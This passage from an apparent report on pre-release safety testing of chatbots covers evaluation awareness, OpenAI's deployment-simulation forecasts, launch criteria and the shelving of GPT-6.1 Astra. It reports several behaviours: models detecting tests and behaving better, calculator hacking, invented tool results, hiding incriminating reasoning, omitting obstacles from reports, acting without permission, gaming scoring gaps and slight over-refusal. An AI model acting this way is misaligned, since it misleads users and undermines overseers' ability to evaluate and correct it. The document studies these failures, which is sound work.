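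Tests also cover only the failures that somebody has foreseen. A test for hateful or violent content, for example, would not have found what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It usually recognised the tests by their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

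A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before each answer for signs that it had. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably in a test of its behaviour in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, it did so 0.018% of the time.

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has influenced test results for its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn said that some of the training meant to make o3 behave better had at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

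Most of this evidence concerns deception and cheating, not health advice or flattery. But a written medical case with four answer choices looks very much like an exam question, and a model might answer it more carefully than it would a worried parent's message. Researchers already know that the format of a medical question can change the score, whether or not this is the cause.

### How many clean trials are enough

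Even a perfectly realistic test contains a limited number of conversations. Suppose a model gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

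The last column below applies the bound to 1.2 billion uses, or one use by each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 1.2 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | 0.31% | 3.75 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 12 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test with no failures can't show that. To bring the bound down to 12 failures, a developer would have to generate and grade 300 million answers.

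The rule is also optimistic because it assumes independent trials. The 960 responses in the study of ChatGPT Health came from only 60 cases, so even if none had failed, they might have counted as only 60 trials, which would give an upper bound of about 5%. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure, and if the grader catches only half, the bound doubles.

Looking for failures that nobody has named yet takes even more data. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of failure. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind once it had occurred ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only failures more common than about 1 in 35,000. With a perfect grader and one known failure to look for, finding no cases in a sample of that size would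 rule out rates above about 1 in 233,000.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI, tried to solve the problem of unrealistic prompts by using real ones. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with the candidate model and counts its failures. It has six steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
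2. Have the candidate model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze the grader's instructions for every kind on it.
5. Grade the answers. The share that the grader flags for each kind of failure is the forecast.
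6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model about a headache, received advice, and then wrote that bright light had started to hurt. The simulation would keep those three messages and have the candidate model answer the last one. Because the conversation is real, the developer doesn't have to imagine how a frightened person would describe the symptom.

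Replayed conversations also contain few signs that they are tests. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The researchers tested only GPT-5.2 this way, and a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

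The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. A GPT-5 grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

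Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, half were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The researchers also predicted whether failures would become more or less common by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's hard-prompt tests.

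Those 13 cases favour the simulation, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Three of the 13 cases concerned extremist content. No model had failed any hard prompt on that subject, so the tests predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. The three cases still reveal a weakness of hard prompts, because a test that every model passes is useless for detecting change.

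A much simpler forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but not this comparison, which OpenAI's announcement also left out.

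What matters for a launch is whether to believe the simulation when it predicts a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5 times. The rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of the eight. This table shows some of the forecasts that bear most closely on honesty and mental health, as failures per 100,000 answers:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
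|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating something its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

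The method did best in the first row, where the simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. However, it forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. It also predicted that encouragement of emotional reliance would fall slightly, but it more than doubled. A developer relying on these forecasts would have expected improvements in four of the six rows where things got worse.

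To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced its real failure rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT's to generate answers, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but they have not yet published any that show this.

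Changes in traffic caused some of the error too. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but it still suggests that a developer should replay conversations from the last few weeks rather than the last few months.

The timing of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The researchers publicly filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before its release. They later made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before looking at the results. The published figures come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not beat either the hard-prompt tests or the previous model's rates by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts narrowly beat the hard-prompt tests (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers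 had corrected an error after seeing the results and advise against treating this as confirmation.

They deserve credit for reporting all of this, including a copying mistake whose correction made their method look worse. But they assessed their employer's method on their employer's private data, and no outside team appears to have published a replication.

### A weaker version with public conversations

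Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because they can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

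In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made surprisingly good forecasts from old WildChat conversations, even though about two-thirds of their sample had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. The forecasts were much worse for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

Many of the graders for dishonesty read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error on those failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

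Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, the replay and Petri rankings were almost identical. This agreement is useful for comparing companies, which cannot see each other's traffic. It does not show that either ranking reflects rare, serious failures because, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, both could mainly reflect how good a model is at ordinary conversation. They also work for OpenAI and helped write the main study, so their results are not independent confirmation. If developers published predicted and actual failure rates, outsiders could test the forecasts without seeing private conversations.

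### Which hazards the simulation reaches

The simulation covers only part of the problem of false information. Its category for fabricated facts counts statements that the model presents as true even though its own reasoning indicates otherwise. GPT-5.4's rate of 322 per 100,000 therefore excludes honest mistakes and is not its overall rate of misinformation. In OpenAI's earlier chart of factual errors, 4.8% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5, or 4,800 per 100,000, contained at least one major incorrect claim. The models and samples differ, but the gap is far too large to use one figure in place of the other. A developer could also count honest mistakes in the simulation if the grader could check facts.

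None of the study's 20 categories covers medical advice. A developer could write a grader for under-triage, but it would have to rely on what the user had typed, whereas doctors can agree in advance on what care a written test case requires. The study also excluded conversations with attached files, and so would have missed many that included photographs of rashes or copies of test results.

Two categories, emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, come close to manipulation, but none covers flattery. More seriously, the simulation grades one answer at a time, so it can't detect harm that builds over many conversations. For example, a person may gradually stop seeing friends without ever receiving an answer that a grader would flag.

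The candidate model continues conversations in which the old model wrote the earlier replies. The Oxford audit of chatbots on mental health showed that an early reply can affect later ones. If the candidate flatters users more than the old model did, it will continue a more sensible conversation than it would have produced itself, and its failures may look rarer than they will be after release. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their graders labelled only the final answer, which may not be enough to detect a gradual change.

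The study also excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for questions they find embarrassing or frightening. The researchers tested only models that reason before answering, but ChatGPT's default in May 2026 was the faster GPT-5.5 Instant.

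All the results depend on the grader. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing the two can fail to reveal its mistakes. If it misses half of all dangerous answers, the forecast may match the measurement perfectly while both are half the true rate. The graders for dishonesty may also become less reliable, because some of them check the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

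### Simulated customers at Nubank

Another way to test whole conversations is to simulate the users too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this with the AI agents that help its Brazilian customers with their bank cards. A language model plays a customer with a particular problem and replies to the agent. When the agent tries to look up a delivery or order a new card, the simulator makes up a plausible result, so no real account changes.

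To check the simulator, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a card-delivery agent. A language model graded every conversation on five criteria. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance roughly one time in eight.

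The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. An agent tested on such customers gets more information than it will in practice. This is a bigger problem in health, where real people often leave out the key symptom. Nubank's experts correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones from the text alone.

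Nubank uses the simulator to decide which versions to test live, not to forecast how often they will fail. The researchers tested 29 configurations built on openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one they favoured failed to retrieve information correctly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing agent. They rewrote its prompt to reduce these failures before any customer used it. In the later live test, the share of sessions in which customers solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

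Nubank's results show that simulation can help a company find a better agent, but they do not show how much of the gain came from simulation, because no comparable team worked without it. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. Nubank also has an easier job than the developer of a general chatbot, because its agent handles a small range of requests whose outcomes are usually clear, such as whether a customer got a new card. When Bean and colleagues simulated people seeking medical advice, the simulated users' performance did not predict how real users performed.

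The developer of a public chatbot could use replayed conversations to estimate failure rates and simulated users to find out whether a candidate model gets worse over ten or twenty turns. Replayed conversations have realistic messages but stop after one new answer. Simulated users may not behave like real people, but they can keep talking as long as the tester likes.

### Searching for rare failures

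OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had already passed three billion messages a day in August 2025, and at that volume a failure at this limit would occur 15,000 times a day. Enlarging the sample enough to find much rarer failures takes a lot of computing.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester takes answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. If this unsafe version gives a particular bad answer with probability *q* and the real model gives it with probability *p*, each occurrence counts as *p*/*q* of a failure. For example, if the unsafe version gives the answer once in 1,000 attempts and the real model once in a million, 10,000 attempts with the unsafe version will produce it about ten times. Each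 occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.01 failures in 10,000 attempts, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about a million attempts to find a single case.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) reports a related method that blends a model with a less safe variant. In a test on a small model, this method needed 30 times fewer samples than the ordinary approach. A developer would still need a realistic set of prompts, because an estimate for one prompt doesn't show how many people will type it.

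Williams and colleagues suggest applying a similar idea to the conversations themselves, by sampling more of those likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that helps find such conversations using simple classifiers and reasoning models.

In expert adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people who know a subject well try to make the model fail. Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, traced the term "red-teaming" to cybersecurity and quoted Paul Röttger, one of OpenAI's testers for GPT-4, on how difficult it is to predict the ways people will use such models. This difficulty is a good reason to have many kinds of testers. For example, a psychiatrist knows that repeated reassurance can worsen obsessive-compulsive disorder and can look for such reassurance in an afternoon, while a random sample may contain no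 clear example.

Automated testers can test more cases. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with programs that probe the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI also tests the model on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message.

Adversarial testing can prove that a failure is possible, but the number of failures it finds depends on how hard the testers try. If 50 experts find nothing in a week, that is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because their prompts are not a random sample of what users will send. Testers may also focus on deliberate misuse. To find harm from ordinary use, a developer should ask them to imitate vulnerable people who mean no harm, such as a teenager who skips meals or a widower who talks to nobody but the system.

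Developers can then add the failures that testers find to the simulation as categories. For example, if a psychiatrist gets the candidate model to reassure an anxious user repeatedly, the developer can write a grader for that behaviour and run it on replayed conversations. If the grader detects it in 20 of a million answers, the developer has a rough estimate of the rate. If it detects none, the upper bound under the 3/*n* rule is still 3,600 cases in 1.2 billion uses, and the developer has to judge how bad each would be.

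## Deciding whether to launch

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs both an estimated failure rate and a launch criterion, which is a condition the model must meet before release. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra has sections on health, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. A test on one of these subjects becomes a launch criterion only when the developer decides which scores would stop the release, preferably before seeing the results.

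### Four launch criteria

Suppose a developer wants to replace its current chatbot model. It replays a million past conversations through the current model and a million through the candidate. Graders find that 60 of the current model's answers and 80 of the candidate's could seriously injure someone. For simplicity, assume that the failures are independent and the graders miss none.

The simplest criterion is a ceiling, *c*, on the failure rate. The developer releases the candidate only if

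95% upper bound on the candidate's failure rate < *c*

Using the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the estimate reduces the risk of approving a system because its test sample happened to contain few failures. If the limit is 100 harmful answers per million conversations, a candidate with 80 failures in a million conversations passes narrowly, because its upper bound is about 96 per million.

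A developer can choose the ceiling, *c*, by dividing the number of harmful answers it will tolerate each week by the number of conversations it expects that week. A fixed ceiling allows more harmful answers as use of the product grows. A ceiling can also keep a worse model in service. If the current model gave 150 harmful answers per million conversations and the candidate gave 120, a ceiling below 120 per million would block the improvement.

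A non-inferiority criterion, which researchers also use in drug trials, requires the candidate to be no worse than the current model by more than a set margin, *m*. If the two failure rates are *p*(new) and *p*(old) and each model answers *n* conversations, the candidate passes when

*p*(new) − *p*(old) + 1.645 × √[(*p*(new) + *p*(old)) / *n*] < *m*

When failures are rare, the left-hand side is the 95% upper bound on the difference in failure rates. With a margin of 30 per million, the candidate fails even though its estimated rate is only 20 per million higher, because the upper bound is 20 + 19.5 = 39.5 per million.

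More testing could reverse that result. If the developer replayed four million conversations with each model and found the same rates, the upper bound would fall to 29.7 and the candidate would pass, even though the data would leave little doubt that it was worse than the current model. Five successive releases, each worse than the last by 20 per million, could raise the rate from 60 to 160 without any of them failing the test. To prevent this, the developer can compare each candidate with the best earlier model instead of the latest one.

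Developers also check for many kinds of failure. With a million conversations per model, a candidate exactly as safe as the current model would meet this margin about 86% of the time. If the developer applied the margin to 20 independent kinds of failure with similar rates, the candidate would meet it for all 20 only about 5% of the time. The developer therefore needs larger samples, wider margins or a short list of failures that can each block a launch.

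Another criterion is that people do better with the candidate than with whatever they would otherwise consult. Suppose the developer gives written medical problems to 4,000 volunteers and randomly assigns half of them to the candidate and half to their usual methods. If 20% of the candidate's users choose too little care, compared with 24% of the others, the candidate passes with a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.6). This standard is sensible for a new product but too weak for an update, because most users would otherwise consult the current model.

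Finally, the developer can require the benefits to outweigh the harms, with each harm weighted by its severity:

extra benefits − (severity weight × extra injuries) > 0

Suppose that, per million conversations, the candidate solves 5,000 more minor problems than the current model but also gives 20 more harmful answers. Each solved problem counts as one unit of benefit, and each injury as 2,000 units of harm. If one in 20 of the extra harmful answers injures somebody, there is one extra injury, and the candidate passes with 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units. If one in four does, there are five extra injuries, and the candidate fails with 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000 units. Developers rarely know what share of harmful answers cause injuries, so they could reach either conclusion in good faith from the same test results. Some people would also reject this calculation whatever weight it gave an injury,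 because it lets small conveniences for many people make up for a grave injury to one.

| Criterion | Requirement | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Below 100 harmful answers per million conversations | At most 96 | Pass |
| Margin | Less than 30 per million above the current model | At most 39.5 above | Fail |
| Alternatives | Fewer bad decisions than with usual methods | 4 points fewer | Pass |
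| Net benefit | Above zero | 3,000 units, if one harmful answer in 20 injures somebody | Pass |

A developer that had not chosen its criterion beforehand could launch this model and truthfully advertise three passes. For an update to a widely used product, requiring both the ceiling and the margin for every serious hazard would be safer, because the developer can measure what these two criteria depend on. It could then choose among the passing candidates by net benefit.

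### The case for releasing early

OpenAI favours "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of systems and using the experience from each to make the next one safer. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by rehearsing. It now expects steady progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

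Developers cannot foresee in testing everything the public will do with a chatbot, so OpenAI wants to learn from real use as well as from theory. Its own record supports this, since even its replays of real conversations badly underestimated some of GPT-5.4's failures. This is a reason to involve some real users before relying on a test, but a few thousand may be enough to reveal a common fault.

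OpenAI also argues that a series of releases gives society time to adapt. Schools, for instance, can rewrite their homework rules before a much better system appears. However, thezvi points out that the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on language models and brought OpenAI a lot of capital. A release can therefore make the next system arrive sooner and leave people less time to adjust.

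Another premise is that early systems are too weak to do much damage. thezvi doubts that progress is smooth enough to rely on this, and lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the models that abruptly opened up new uses. Precautions that were adequate for one model may fail with the next. Damage from ordinary use also depends on how many people are exposed. GPT-4o was a modest system by today's standards, but its sycophantic update went to a product with 500 million weekly users. The premise was more plausible in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now considers that decision overcautious.

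The last premise is that delay withholds benefits. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom*, an essay against rushed launches, concedes that slower deployment delays help for people poorly served by health and legal services. In the invented example, with 1.2 billion conversations a week, each week's delay would leave 6 million minor problems unsolved. It would also prevent 24,000 harmful answers and, assuming one injury for every 20 harmful answers, 1,200 injuries. Researchers have not yet shown that chatbots help members of the public make better medical decisions, so it is uncertain how much real users lose from a delay.

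Together, the premises reasonably support releasing a system that the developer can monitor and withdraw. thezvi accepts iterative deployment for present systems on roughly those terms, provided that the developer also uses it to learn when to stop. He would allow bolder releases of models that run only on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. The premises give much less support to releasing an update to everyone at once, because a developer can find most faults by releasing it to far fewer people.

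### The case for proving safety first

In his May 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Gary Marcus asked for independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release as part of a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation". Marcus, a scientist who has founded two AI companies, said the industry's preferred plan amounted to "trust us".

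One reason to refuse that trust is that users have not agreed to the risk. Most have accepted some terms of service, but Stanford Law School argues that ticking a box is not consent if people misunderstand what they are using. People who speak fluently about a subject usually know it, so a fluent chatbot seems more competent than it is, even if a notice warns of errors. Some of the people harmed never accept any terms. Marcus told the senators about a law professor whom a chatbot falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. This can happen to people who have never used a chatbot.

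The people harmed also rarely share in the profit. Suppose the developer in the invented example would pay, through lawsuits and lost customers, only a tenth of the cost of each injury. It would then count an injury as 200 units instead of 2,000, and would launch even if the candidate caused five extra injuries per million conversations, because the 5,000-unit benefit would still exceed the 1,000 units it counted for injuries. This bias can be smaller in practice, since the developer does not receive the whole benefit either, particularly from people who use the product for free. But the developer sees new subscriptions within days, while an injury may never be traced to a conversation.

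The developer also usually chooses the tests, graders and pass mark for its own product, and it decides which results to publish. OpenAI, for instance, has often reported a drop in errors without giving the original error rate.

The limits of testing are a poor excuse for skipping obvious tests, because some failures are easy to find before release. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. According to Stanford Law School, within days Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the charity shut it down. A tester posing as a caller would very likely have found the problem in an afternoon.

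Supporters of early release can reply that nobody can prove a chatbot safe. Clean test results never rule out a rare failure, so requiring proof would keep every system off the market. People who would have benefited from a delayed model did not consent to the delay either.

Critics can answer that they are asking for a stated standard of evidence, which is less than proof, and that a developer can learn from real use by recruiting volunteers who understand the risk. Volunteers can reveal common failures, but a few thousand of them will probably never encounter the rare ones. This leaves a narrower dispute over how much evidence a developer needs before each increase in the number of users, and who should judge that evidence.

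### What drug trials offer

A drug trial has a control group, so researchers can separate the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. OpenAI's counts of users in distress had no control group. Randomised studies of chatbots and medical decisions already use them. Software is also easier to randomise than pills, because the developer can assign a model to each user automatically and most users will not know which one they have.

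Drug researchers also register in advance which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't search the results for a flattering one. Without registration, a developer that measured satisfaction, error rates and emotional reliance could report whichever improved. The date of registration also matters. OpenAI's researchers filed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 only after its release.

In large drug trials, a committee of experts with no stake in the drug reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial early. The committee follows rules written before the trial began. A chatbot developer could appoint a similar committee and publish any of its advice that the developer rejects.

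Regulators approve drugs before anyone can rule out rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Doctors discover many rare side effects only after approval. People who ask for "clinical trials" of chatbots should expect them to rule out common harms and leave rare ones for monitoring after release.

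The comparison also fails because a chatbot changes far more often than a drug. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. Researchers could finish a trial of medical decisions like the one by Bean and colleagues in that time, but not a six-month study of dependence.

When a company copies an approved drug, regulators usually accept evidence that the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original, in place of a full trial. Language models have no equivalent measurement, and even a small change to a system prompt can make a model worse, as Claude Code's users found. A workable compromise would be to run a full trial for each major model and apply a strict margin to the updates in between.

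Drugs also have a stated purpose and dose. Regulators approve a pill for high blood pressure in adults, whereas a chatbot's users may ask about a rash, a divorce and an election. No single trial could cover all these uses, although a developer could run separate trials for health advice and emotional support. The drug approval model best fits a product sold for one purpose, such as ChatGPT Health.

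Trials can also miss effects on people outside them. If a chatbot convinces its users of a false story, they may repeat it to the control group, and the difference between the groups will then understate the harm. Similarly, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that his research shows testers can't always predict how a group of AI agents will behave by testing each one alone.

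One reason to require less evidence before launching a chatbot than a drug is that a developer can withdraw a model from all its users within days, while some drugs do lasting damage before anyone notices. Withdrawal limits the harm from faults that quickly become obvious, but it does little for someone who has already followed fatal advice.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It had planned to release the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the original Wall Street Journal report, called this a rare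 case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Either fault could harm an ordinary user. For instance, someone might ask the model to cancel a subscription, be told that it had, and keep paying for months.

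The model had also improved at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, and it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps trying after a refusal will finish more tasks but also overstep more often.

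The test OpenAI described resembles a margin test, because it compared the candidate with the previous model and did not let gains in some areas make up for losses in others. But Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a ceiling. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 that behaviour problems could block a launch, and it kept that promise here despite the drawbacks. Baronchelli noted that the company had not disclosed enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

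The other scientists the Science Media Centre consulted also welcomed the decision, with reservations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying fault. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield described the decision as one small step and called for enforceable government rules, which he considered more useful than talk of slowing down.

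Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. Taken literally, his standard would rule out every chatbot, since they all sometimes fail. It fits this case better than most because OpenAI already had a model on the market that did better on the same tests, so users lost some improvements but kept a working product.

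OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base as the cancelled model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the new model as OpenAI's most capable for complex professional projects.

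GPT-6.2 Astra had a fault similar to GPT-6.1's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The omissions may have been rarer or less serious than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI may have decided that the benefits now outweighed them. Outsiders would need all three models' failure rates on the same tests to find out. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, so its good scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use than GPT-6 Astra's were.

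A result from outside the company is more favourable. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI, measured how often models cheat by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Both findings can be right, because cheating on a score is a different fault from leaving a problem out of a report.

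In late November, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation to ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reported that it hallucinated much less than its predecessor but refused legitimate requests slightly more often on difficult tests. Only paying customers received it at first, and OpenAI gave no date for releasing it to free users.

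### Who can stop a launch

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He doubts that OpenAI is candid, because it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also doubts that any company can judge fairly when it earns more by having the best model on the market.

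There are reasons to keep the developer involved. It knows the model best and can act within hours, while a government office might take months over a model that will be obsolete by then. An official who blocks a useful model is seldom blamed for what people lose, so a regulator may err towards caution. Barez added that companies might gain control of the rules and use them for their own benefit.

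These objections count against giving an outside body sole control, but not against giving it a veto. The developer could propose a launch, and an independent evaluator with full access to the model could block it if the model failed criteria that both had published in advance. Inside the company, the people who want to ship should not control the pay or promotion of the person who can block a launch. Each extra veto will block some good models as well as bad ones, so it makes sense to reserve this procedure for major models and serious hazards.

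A developer that spends another month on testing may lose customers to its competitors unless they do the same. Jackson reports that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and he expects companies that are further behind to be under even more pressure to launch. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, but the timing alone does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards.

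The risk of an unsafe release also grows with the number of competitors. Suppose five companies each have an unsafe model and an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Only that company's customers would be exposed at first, but its rivals would then have to match it or explain why they were waiting.

Competition could also reward caution if customers could see which models were safer. Customers notice when a chatbot is slow or writes badly, but hardly any will use it enough to measure a rare failure. Published comparisons can supply some of that information. In Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A margin measured against a company's own last model would not close gaps like these, because a company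 with a poor model could keep releasing equally poor ones.

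## Releasing in stages

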